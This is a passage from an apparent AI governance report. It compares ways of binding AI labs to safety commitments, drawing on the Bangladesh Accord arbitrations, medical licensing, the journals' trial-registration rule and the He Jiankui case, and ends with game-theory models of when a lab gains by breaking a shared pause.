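2. Engineers who worked for neither the brand nor the factory inspected the structure, wiring and fire safety.
3. The factory owner, the brands and the workers' representatives received the report, and the inspectors published the results.
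4. The factory had to make repairs by set deadlines, and the brands had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.
5. If a factory refused, its brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
6. If a brand failed in its own duties, the unions could take it to arbitration.

The brands' leverage came from their orders. A factory that supplied several signatories could lose all of their business by refusing to replace a locked gate with a fire door. A brand that demanded this alone might have lost the supplier to a competitor with looser requirements.

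Engineers inspected more than 2,000 factories and found more than 150,000 hazards, according to BIDS, a Bangladeshi research institute. That count does not show how many hazards were repaired. *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023), an assessment by BIGD, another Bangladeshi institute, concluded that factory buildings had become much safer and that most factories had established a culture of health and safety. The Bangladesh Accord had not tried to raise workers' wages, which the assessment found were still among the lowest in the world.

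### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 the unions used their right to arbitration against two brands. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines nor agreed terms that would let the suppliers pay for them. The unions also sought hazard pay for workers, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017).

The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered the cases. The parties form a new tribunal for each dispute, as the Court has no standing bench of judges. The Court's *Termination Order* (2018) gives a detailed chronology of the first case.

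The unions filed that case on 8 July 2016 and the second on 11 October. They chose a Norwegian professor as one arbitrator, and the brands chose a British barrister. The two sides could not agree on a president, so the Permanent Court's secretary-general appointed an American lawyer on 3 February 2017, almost seven months after the first filing. The same three arbitrators heard both cases.

On 4 September 2017, the tribunal rejected the brands' argument that it should not hear the claims, finding that the unions had met the Bangladesh Accord's conditions for arbitration. It also allowed basic facts about the cases to be made public, but not the brands' names. The unions had filed their evidence and expert reports in June, and the brands filed theirs on 29 September. In early November, the tribunal ordered both sides to hand over certain documents.

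On 23 November, the day after a further order about documents, the first brand and the unions suspended their case to negotiate. They told the tribunal on 15 December that they had settled. In the second case, the tribunal issued another order about documents on 10 January 2018, and the parties announced a settlement eight days later. The timing suggests that the brands wanted to avoid disclosing more. But a full hearing was due in March, which would have given both sides a reason to settle anyway.

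The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. According to Textile World's *Global Unions Reach $2.3 Million Bangladesh Accord Settlement With Multinational Brand* (2018), $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 was for a union fund to support workers in global supply chains. The amount the first brand paid is confidential. Together the settlements covered more than 200 factories, according to *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), a note by the law firm LALIVE.

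Both brands had met the terms of their settlements by 26 June 2018, and the tribunal closed the cases on 17 July, just over two years after the first filing. Because it never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement, the settlements provided money for repairs but set no precedent for how much help other brands owed their suppliers.

Arbitration let the unions pursue their claims when the brands disagreed, which IndustriALL could not do against Mercedes-Benz. The brands could not rewrite the agreement or decide for themselves whether they had complied, and they had to produce evidence for arbitrators they did not control before a scheduled hearing. They paid, but confidentiality kept their names from the public. An AI lab that breaks its safety framework is publicly named but faces no financial penalty.

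Arbitration was also expensive. The two federations had to deposit €150,000 for the cases and split the tribunal's costs equally with the brands. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* credits the law firm Covington & Burling with making the settlements possible by representing the unions for free. A union without free lawyers might have had to drop a good claim.

### Enforcing an award in another country

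A tribunal cannot seize assets, so a winner may need a court to collect the money. The 1958 New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, makes this possible across borders. If a brand lost in The Hague and refused to pay, the unions could take the award to a court in any member country where the brand had shops, stock or a bank account.

That court does not rehear the dispute. It can refuse to enforce the award only on limited grounds, such as that the loser never validly agreed to arbitrate, that the loser had no fair chance to present its case, or that enforcement would violate the country's public policy. Ordinary court judgments are often harder to enforce abroad because no treaty with such wide membership covers them.

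The convention cannot bring a company before a tribunal unless the company has agreed to arbitrate, either in advance or once a dispute has arisen. The United States and China are both members, but each applies the convention only to disputes that its own law considers commercial. In the two Bangladesh cases the brands paid voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether duties towards a supplier's workers counted as commercial. An award of money is easier to enforce than an order to do something, such as admit inspectors.

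### Did the binding terms make the difference?

The Bangladesh Accord can be roughly compared with a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Most North American brands avoided the Accord, and 29 of them formed the Alliance, according to *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, a critical article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. The Alliance also inspected factories and required repairs, but the companies made the agreement among themselves, and unions had no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration.

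After five years, Devex reported wide agreement that workers in factories under either scheme were safer than before, which suggests that a scheme can improve safety without binding arbitration. But the Alliance's members had the same disaster in mind as the brands in the Bangladesh Accord, faced similar public pressure, and knew that reporters and activists would compare the two groups. A voluntary scheme might have achieved less without a stricter rival beside it, but we can't tell from either scheme's record.

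*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2019) estimates how the response to the Rana Plaza collapse affected clothing workers in Bangladesh. It uses six rounds of a national labour survey from 2003 to 2016 to compare changes among clothing workers with changes among workers in other industries that had followed parallel trends before the collapse. Working conditions improved, as intended. Women's wages and their chances of having a formal contract also rose at first, but in later years clothing workers fared worse than the comparison group in several respects.

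*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the disaster and the activism that followed left Bangladesh with far fewer clothing factories and jobs than it would otherwise have had. It compares the country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases that stands in for a Bangladesh without those events. Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer clothing factories than this estimate by 2016, and 28.3% fewer people working in them by 2017. BIGD describes an industry that continued to grow, so most of the "missing" jobs are probably ones that factories never created.

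Both studies measure the whole response to the disaster. The government also raised the minimum wage, and some buyers became reluctant to use small factories or those that subcontracted, so neither study can isolate the effect of the Bangladesh Accord, let alone that of its arbitration clause. They do show that an agreement can harm people who never signed it. Workers whose unsafe factory closed may have been less likely to die at work, but they may also have lost wages they badly needed.

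### From Bangladesh to an international agreement

The first Bangladesh Accord lasted five years. Brands could have let it lapse, but a second one took effect in May 2018. It specified that the Permanent Court of Arbitration would administer future cases, so the parties should not have to agree on an administrator after a dispute has begun.

When the second agreement was about to expire in 2021, activists campaigned successfully to keep the brands legally liable. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021) reports that the new International Accord was legally binding for 26 months. A programme for Pakistan began in January 2023. That November the accord was renewed for three years, with an automatic extension for another three (International Accord, 2023). A separate agreement now covers safety in Bangladesh,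 where a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, oversees the work.

The secretariat of the International Accord (2026) announced on 9 September that a record 300 brands had signed. They have headquarters in 26 countries and buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. Their suppliers there include more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers. Legal liability has evidently not deterred brands from signing, although those that object to it can stay out.

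Private inspection is still needed. The International Growth Centre (2025) relays a recurring complaint that Bangladesh's state inspectorate has too few inspectors for the number of factories. The Centre recommends encouraging private safety firms, some founded by people with experience of the two earlier schemes. Factories now hire these firms themselves, which gives inspectors a reason to please the factory. The Bangladesh Accord avoided this problem because the brands paid for the inspections.

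### Why did brands sign, and would AI labs?

The Rana Plaza collapse gave the brands an urgent reason to accept binding terms. No one could deny the deaths, and labels in the rubble linked them to familiar shops. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the results, credits media coverage and activism with unprecedented coordination between activists, unions and buyers. Unions were ready to negotiate and could sign for the workers' side. Each brand also knew that many competitors would share the cost.

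The terms were also bearable. Most of the building work took place in other companies' factories, and brands could keep designing and selling clothes as before. For a global company, $2.3 million is a modest sum. Fitting fire doors in Dhaka factories also has little effect on style, price or speed of delivery, which brands compete on.

Like the brands, AI labs care about their reputations and have had a warning, in their case the break-ins of summer 2026. There are far fewer labs than brands, so a handful of signatures could cover most of the frontier. The break-ins led to the White House Accord, which the companies signed with the president rather than with anyone who could bring a claim against them. No one died in the break-ins, and the labs have faced less public pressure than the brands did after Rana Plaza.

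Labs would also have to restrict their own core work. Under a rule on pacing, a lab could lose its lead, its investors and its best staff, a much greater sacrifice than helping a supplier pay for repairs. Independent inspection would be easier to accept, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed in principle to embedded evaluators. A binding promise to admit evaluators would add legal force to something both labs say they want.

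A promise as specific as an engineer's repair list would also help. An arbitrator can decide fairly easily whether a factory installed a fire door by March, but would find it much harder to judge whether a lab's safeguards are "adequate". A slow answer may also be of little use, and the first Bangladesh case took 17 months to settle. If the Midas Project had been able to bring a claim over GPT-5.3-Codex when OpenAI released it in February 2026, a settlement at that speed would have come in July 2027, long after OpenAI had replaced the model.

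## Do professional codes bind people across borders?

Unlike framework agreements and the Bangladesh Accord, which put duties on companies, professional codes put duties on individuals, who take their skills with them when they change employer or country. A code has force abroad if someone there controls something the person needs, such as a licence to practise or space in a leading journal. Otherwise, its force depends on what colleagues think.

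### A doctor's licence

In Britain, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors and publishes the standards they must meet. It investigates serious complaints and can take doctors before a tribunal, which can restrict their work, suspend them or remove them from the register, after which they can't lawfully practise. Most rich countries have a similar system, although in the United States each state has its own medical board.

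This power is only partly private. Doctors have a large say in the standards, but Parliament made registration compulsory. Without such a law, a doctor expelled by an association could carry on treating patients.

No international body licenses doctors, so a ban in one country does not automatically apply in another. Regulators rely on telling one another about bans. They usually ask a foreign applicant for a certificate of good standing from wherever the applicant has worked. In the European Union, a regulator that bans or restricts a doctor must alert the other member states within three days.

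The certificates can fail badly, leaving patients in one country unprotected by restrictions imposed on a doctor in another. Oregon's medical board restricted the surgeon Jayant Patel's practice in 2000, and he gave up his New York licence the following year. In 2003 he obtained registration in Queensland, Australia, by concealing this history, and the board there did not notice that part of his Oregon certificate was missing. He operated at a hospital in Bundaberg until 2005, when a nurse's complaints about him became public and a journalist found his American record through an internet search. Patel pleaded guilty in 2013 to fraud over his registration.

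### The journals' rule on clinical trials

Researchers need medical journals for their careers, and drug companies need them to persuade doctors, so journals have influence over both even though they license no one. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors used this influence to stop companies and researchers from hiding trials with disappointing results. Its members, who included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if it was on a public register before the first patient enrolled.

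The registration rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists 20 items that researchers had to fill in, including the treatment, the sponsor and the main outcome the trial would measure. The editors exempted the earliest safety trials, and decided case by case on other exploratory studies because they feared slowing innovation.

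The editors who signed that statement worked in nine countries, but their rule reached any researcher in the world who wanted to publish with them. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, measured the response on the main American register:

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
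| Organisations and people registering them | 667 | 1,969 |
| Treatment trials from universities, foundations and similar bodies | 273 | 4,825 |
| Company studies outside the US legal requirement | 77 | 1,348 |

The total rose by 73% in under five months, with a spike in the weeks around 13 September. The study had no comparison group, but the timing strongly suggests that the deadline caused the rise. The last row of the table is also evidence against the main alternative explanation, that companies were catching up with American law. And just over half of the trials that universities, foundations and similar bodies added in this period took place outside the United States.

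Some companies registered their trials but disclosed little. In May, 91% of Merck's entries gave no specific name for the drug, using phrases such as "investigational drug". The editors criticised such entries publicly, and by October Merck had only one left. But 24% of the trials that companies added between May and October left the main outcome blank. The editors required this item, but the register made it optional. A company that leaves it blank can wait for the results and then choose the most flattering outcome.

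Two decades later, many researchers still register late and get published anyway. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most of the researchers had registered late, typically about six months after enrolling their first patient, and 23 trials were not on any register. Journals published 155 of the 176 trials, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rules. Researchers disclosed the problem in only 24 of the published papers.

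Of 72 researchers who had registered late and answered *The BMJ*'s question about it, 60 wrongly said they had registered in advance. Some may have misunderstood, since American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. *The BMJ*'s editors had already flagged the 176 trials, so they don't show how common late registration is overall. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* is a better guide. It found that researchers had registered 64% of 1,091 trials in advance.

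Journals have a reason to apply the registration rule leniently, because a journal that rejects a good but unregistered trial loses it to a competitor. The editors' committee has no way of checking whether journals comply. Until April 2025 it published a list of journals that claimed to follow the rule, but it dropped the list because of doubts about its accuracy.

The 2005 rule also required only registration, so a company could register a trial and never report what it found. In 2007, Congress required many trials to post results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 40.9% had reported on time, and 63.8% had reported at all. The researchers blamed a lack of enforcement.

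The US Food and Drug Administration can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. In March 2026 it instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. By its own analysis, the FDA had no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them. Companies have more reason to avoid posting bad results than to avoid registering a trial, so the comparison with the journals is imperfect. Even so, the editors' credible threat to refuse papers changed behaviour within months, while a legal fine that companies did not expect to pay left large gaps in reporting for years.

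### A code that engineers only read

Software engineers can usually work without a licence or any publications. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, has had a code of ethics since 1972. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but an engineer doesn't need to be a member to get a job.

The code might still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. All imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, saw the ACM code and heard that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others heard only that the company had strong ethical standards.

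Each participant then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations based mostly on real dilemmas. In one, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have copied the data, compared with six of the 56 who had not. None of the 11 situations produced a statistically significant difference, among either students or professionals.

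The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested what the code added to that message. It did not test a code with penalties, but it is a fair test of the hope that engineers will behave better after reading a code of ethics. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known that the ACM code existed.

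More encouragingly, nineteen students mentioned the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat emissions tests, and none was willing to write similar software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to agree. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who did may simply have cared more about ethics already. If knowing about it did affect their answers, publicity about the break-ins of summer 2026 may do more to change AI engineers' choices than another professional code would.

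### The gene-edited babies

Biologists had a much clearer shared norm against making gene-edited babies. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The norm was not absolute, however. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions, and favoured national regulation and voluntary self-regulation over a worldwide ban.

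In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although clinics already had a safe way to keep fathers from passing on the virus. Early in 2017 he had told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible", but five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to create them.

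About 60 people outside the project knew or suspected what he was doing, by the count of a publicist he had hired. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes how some of them reacted:

- Stephen Quake of Stanford, his former supervisor, said he had advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper approval. On hearing of the pregnancy, Quake wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
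- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned him that he was risking the child's health, and asked not to be kept informed.
- William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried to talk him out of it.
- Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate, attended a meeting at which couples discussed consent. Deem's lawyers later said that he did not meet the parents of the edited children.

None of the 60 alerted the public or the wider profession. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, suggest several reasons. An informant might have lost collaborators, scientists expect private correspondence to stay private, and there was no obvious body to tell about an experiment in another country. They argue that scientists nevertheless have a professional duty to report serious misconduct, even if reporting does them some harm, and that earlier disclosure might have prevented the births. They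 also support an international body to receive such reports.

Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, exposed the experiment after finding a description of it in China's official register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had entered it there on 8 November, after the twins were born. He Jiankui was planning to publish a paper, so the journals' registration rule may have been his reason for registering at all.

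The profession then condemned He Jiankui's work almost universally, including in an open statement by 122 Chinese scientists (Braun and Meacham, *The trust game*, 2019). He lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded. A year later, no journal had published his paper on the twins. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) criticized American researchers and universities for giving incomplete accounts of their part. According to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Rice University conducted an ethics investigation of Deem, who left the university.

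The Chinese state imposed the only prison sentences. In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had forged ethical review papers and evaded supervision, though Science notes that the investigators released no proof and included no outsiders. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences. China's guidelines against implanting edited embryos were not legally binding, so the charge was illegal medical practice. The court could punish the three men under a licensing rule, though not under the worldwide norm, because it found that they had broken state regulations and lacked the qualification required for medical work.

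Still, the norm may have restrained other people. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, yet in 2021 Chen and colleagues knew of no other case like He Jiankui's. But the norm worked only on people who expected to be ashamed, and He Jiankui seems to have expected praise. A Chinese state newspaper's website did briefly celebrate the births as a historic breakthrough. An AI researcher who builds a dangerous model may also expect praise and a large bonus.

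### What would give an AI code force?

AI researchers don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for reckless work or be prosecuted for practising without one. Academic venues have some power. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, can reject papers that violate its code of ethics. But a lab can release a model without publishing a paper, and customers can judge the model by using it. Labs also keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so a conference ban would hurt a young academic far more than it would hurt OpenAI.

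The journals' approach might work better if it were adopted by organisations that labs do need. Large customers or cloud companies, for example, could refuse any model unless its developer had publicly registered the planned safety tests before training began. A lab could then not quietly drop a test that went badly. The trial register suggests that labs could begin to comply within months if the threat of refusal were credible, but that the rule would weaken if one cloud company could win business by accepting a model that another had refused.

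A licence would be stronger. A licensed engineer could refuse a dangerous instruction by pointing out that obeying would end her career, and her employer could not replace her with someone unlicensed. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, has argued that people in high-stakes AI jobs should be registered professionals who meet independent standards of competence and ethics.

Most of the prominent proposals in 2026 have targeted companies rather than individual professionals. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). There are good reasons to focus on companies. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, so it would be hard to say whose licence should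 be revoked if the model escaped, whereas a surgeon is answerable for an operation. Labs also still argue about when a model is dangerous, while doctors agree on much of what counts as competent care.

A national licence would face Patel's problem as well, because a researcher who lost it could move to a lab in a country that did not require one. Governments would need a shared register and a promise to honour one another's bans. They would also need to act soon, because as AI systems take over more of the research, people who could hold a licence will make fewer of the decisions. If labs instead agreed among themselves to hire only registered researchers, they might violate competition law, which courts have used to strike down other professions' rules.

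### Should safety-minded researchers leave?

AI researchers have no licence or powerful gatekeeper, so one who thinks her employer is acting dangerously has to rely on her own conscience. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, told such people to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the labs was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that love of his own work had once kept him from thinking about the harm it might do. He said he was not judging those who stayed, but asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

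Bengio offered them a place at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just obtained more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. His warning was therefore also a recruiting pitch, though that doesn't make it wrong. He also conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public.

The main reply is that resignations remove the people most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that those who remain complain less. A lab would probably fill the vacancies with people who worry less about safety. It would also have fewer employees who could recognise a skipped test or a misleading safety report.

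Events in September gave this reply some support. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Their support, like the July statement on pacing, carried weight partly because it came from people still working at frontier labs. But Coxon also described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way add to a lab's expertise and reputation but do little to restrain it.

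Employees who leave an AI company can still have influence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. An evaluator can publish criticism that an employee might have to keep internal, although METR still depends on the labs for access.

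Several people around He Jiankui told him privately that he was wrong, and he went ahead anyway, which shows how little private objections can achieve. Researchers who stay at an AI lab are in a better position than those people only if they are willing to refuse work or take their concerns outside the lab, which can be risky. The day after Bengio's letter appeared, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, though it denies that their views on safety were the reason. A group of researchers could reduce the risk to each member by announcing in advance what would make them all resign, such as the release of a model before outside testers had finished. The lab would then know beforehand that such a decision would make the whole group resign, and its critics would stay as long as it met their conditions.

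## When does it pay a lab to break a shared rule?

A shared rule may fail even if every lab wants it, because each lab may do best by breaking it while the others keep it. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem for AI since at least 2016. The models show what a lab's choice depends on, but they can't predict what a particular lab will do.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two labs have agreed to delay their next training runs. Each can wait or race. The profits below are invented, with Lab A's first in each pair.

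| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 100, 100 | 40, 140 |
| **Lab A races** | 140, 40 | 70, 70 |

Lab A earns more by racing than by waiting, whatever Lab B does. It earns 140 instead of 100 if B waits, and 70 instead of 40 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and earn 70 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing Lab A that B will wait does not give A a reason to wait, since racing earns A an extra 40 if B waits, compared with an extra 30 if B races.

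Now suppose that racing alone brings in only 90, perhaps because customers distrust a lab that breaks its word.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 100, 100 | 40, 90 |
| **Lab A races** | 90, 40 | 70, 70 |

Each lab now wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If both labs expect restraint, neither has a reason to break the agreement, but if both expect a race, they will race. With these figures, Lab A should wait only if it is at least 75% sure that Lab B will too. Inspections could provide that confidence, and the labs might not need penalties.

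The danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose racing, by one lab or both, carries a 30% chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs' profits. In the first table, racing alone is then worth 98 on average, slightly less than the 100 from waiting together. If the chance of disaster is only 20%, racing alone is worth 112 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two chief executives with the same sales forecasts could therefore face different games because they disagree about the risk.

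### Which game do the labs face?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

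A lab would rather see everyone pause than everyone race in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so stating that preference doesn't show which game it is in. The difference would appear only when a lab was sure its rivals would pause. It would then gain by keeping its own word in an assurance game and by breaking it in a prisoner's dilemma. No frontier lab has yet been in that position.

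The labs' actions are slightly better evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no lab would wait alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 without a promise from anyone else. They evidently thought the benefits of a short delay outweighed the drawbacks. Both have also made some of their safety promises depend on how careful their rivals are, as a lab in an assurance game would. However, a lab that simply wanted to race would also find such conditions useful.

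*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between rival economies as a prisoner's dilemma, because each cares about its capabilities relative to the other's. A country that pauses alone falls behind immediately, while the danger from badly controlled AI comes later. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects that view and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

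Whether a lab gains by breaking a shared rule may also depend on what the rule requires. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle such dilemmas, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This distinction seems right for the labs, which risk much less by admitting embedded evaluators than by stopping training.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when each kind of behaviour can last. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a fixed speed, g, slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

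A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The model summarises the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, the danger is too small to restrain anyone, and the firms cannot keep up a slow pace.
- **Between that value and (1 − g)α**, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves, much as in an assurance game.
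- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing can last but an unconditional race cannot, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1 and g to one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep the race going. Nobody knows the effective hazard of real AI development, so we can't use the model to determine which case applies.

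*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

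Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. This suggests that many people will be careful if their rival is. But the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their main predictions had failed, and the participants were not running AI companies. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

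Competition can keep firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and find that this happens above a certain market size.

### How long can a breach stay hidden?

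The tables describe a single decision, but labs compete for years and can punish a rival that breaks a rule. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab may therefore keep a rule because it fears retaliation.

Early models represent the risks of ignoring safety in a simple way. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster, but the more often they do it, the more likely they are to suffer a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others will find out, which leaves the unsafe developer with nothing. Whether breaking a shared rule pays also depends on how long others take to find out.

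Suppose a lab earns C in each period while everyone complies. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, D, for the k periods before its rivals notice. The rule then collapses, and the lab earns P, which is less than C, in every later period. The lab values later profits less, so it multiplies each period's profit by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, once for each period it has to wait. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 today. A lab may have a low δ because it is impatient or expects the race to end soon.

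A lab that always complies earns a total of C/(1 − δ) in today's terms. A lab that cheats earns [D(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Complying pays at least as well as cheating if:

**δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)**

The right-hand side is the extra profit from cheating, divided by the fall in profit once the rule collapses. The left-hand side shrinks as detection takes longer. The table applies the condition to invented figures, with C = 100 and δ = 0.9.

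| Profit while cheating (D) | Profit after collapse (P) | (D − C)/(D − P) | Longest delay the rule survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70 | 0.571 | 5 periods (0.9^5 = 0.590) |
| 200 | 70 | 0.769 | 2 periods (0.9^2 = 0.810) |
| 140 | 0 | 0.286 | 11 periods (0.9^11 = 0.314) |

In the top row, the rule holds with a detection delay of five periods but not six, because 0.9^6 is only 0.531. If cheating pays 200, the rule holds with a delay of two periods but not three. In the bottom row, the labs think an open race would be so dangerous that it would be worth nothing to them, so the rule holds even with much slower detection. If the labs expected the race to end soon, detection would have to be faster. With δ at 0.81, for example, the rule in the top row would hold only with a delay of up to two periods.

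A penalty can make up for slow detection. With D at 200 and a delay of five periods, cheating is worth about 1,232 in today's terms and complying is worth 1,000. Because the lab pays the penalty only after five periods, each unit of it costs the lab 0.59 in today's terms. To offset the gain from cheating, the penalty must be at least 232/0.59, or about 394, which is nearly four periods of honest profit. If the lab thinks there is only a 50% chance it will be made to pay, the penalty must be twice as large.

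Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for firms that can see each other's models only after release. If the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay before rivals can see a model stays below a certain length. A firm that races in secret gains a lead that its rival cannot remove afterwards. For example, if firms are pacing themselves to safety knowledge that grows at half of full speed, six months of secret racing produces a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on a model before its release.

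Faster detection could also make firms delay stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If trust is very low, the race continues until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms might stop at once, but quicker news of a rival's decision can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Still faster detection removes this temptation because waiting no longer brings much advantage.

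### Where the calculation fails

The formula's most serious weakness is that it assumes a cheater will be worse off once its rivals find out. A lab that secretly used AI to speed up its own research might instead gain a permanent lead. Suppose it earns 200 while hidden and 150 in every period afterwards. The right-hand side of the condition is then 100/50, or 2. No power of 0.9 is that large, so retaliation cannot make the lab comply.

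A penalty of about 611 would still deter the lab if it could hide the breach for only one period. But it might be difficult to collect a penalty from a company with a decisive lead, and winning the race could be worth far more than these figures assume. Rivals would therefore have to discover the breach before it decided the race.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a cheater may need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, one of them six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from advances that spread from the leader. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so two years into it, a follower that cheated could catch up in under six months.

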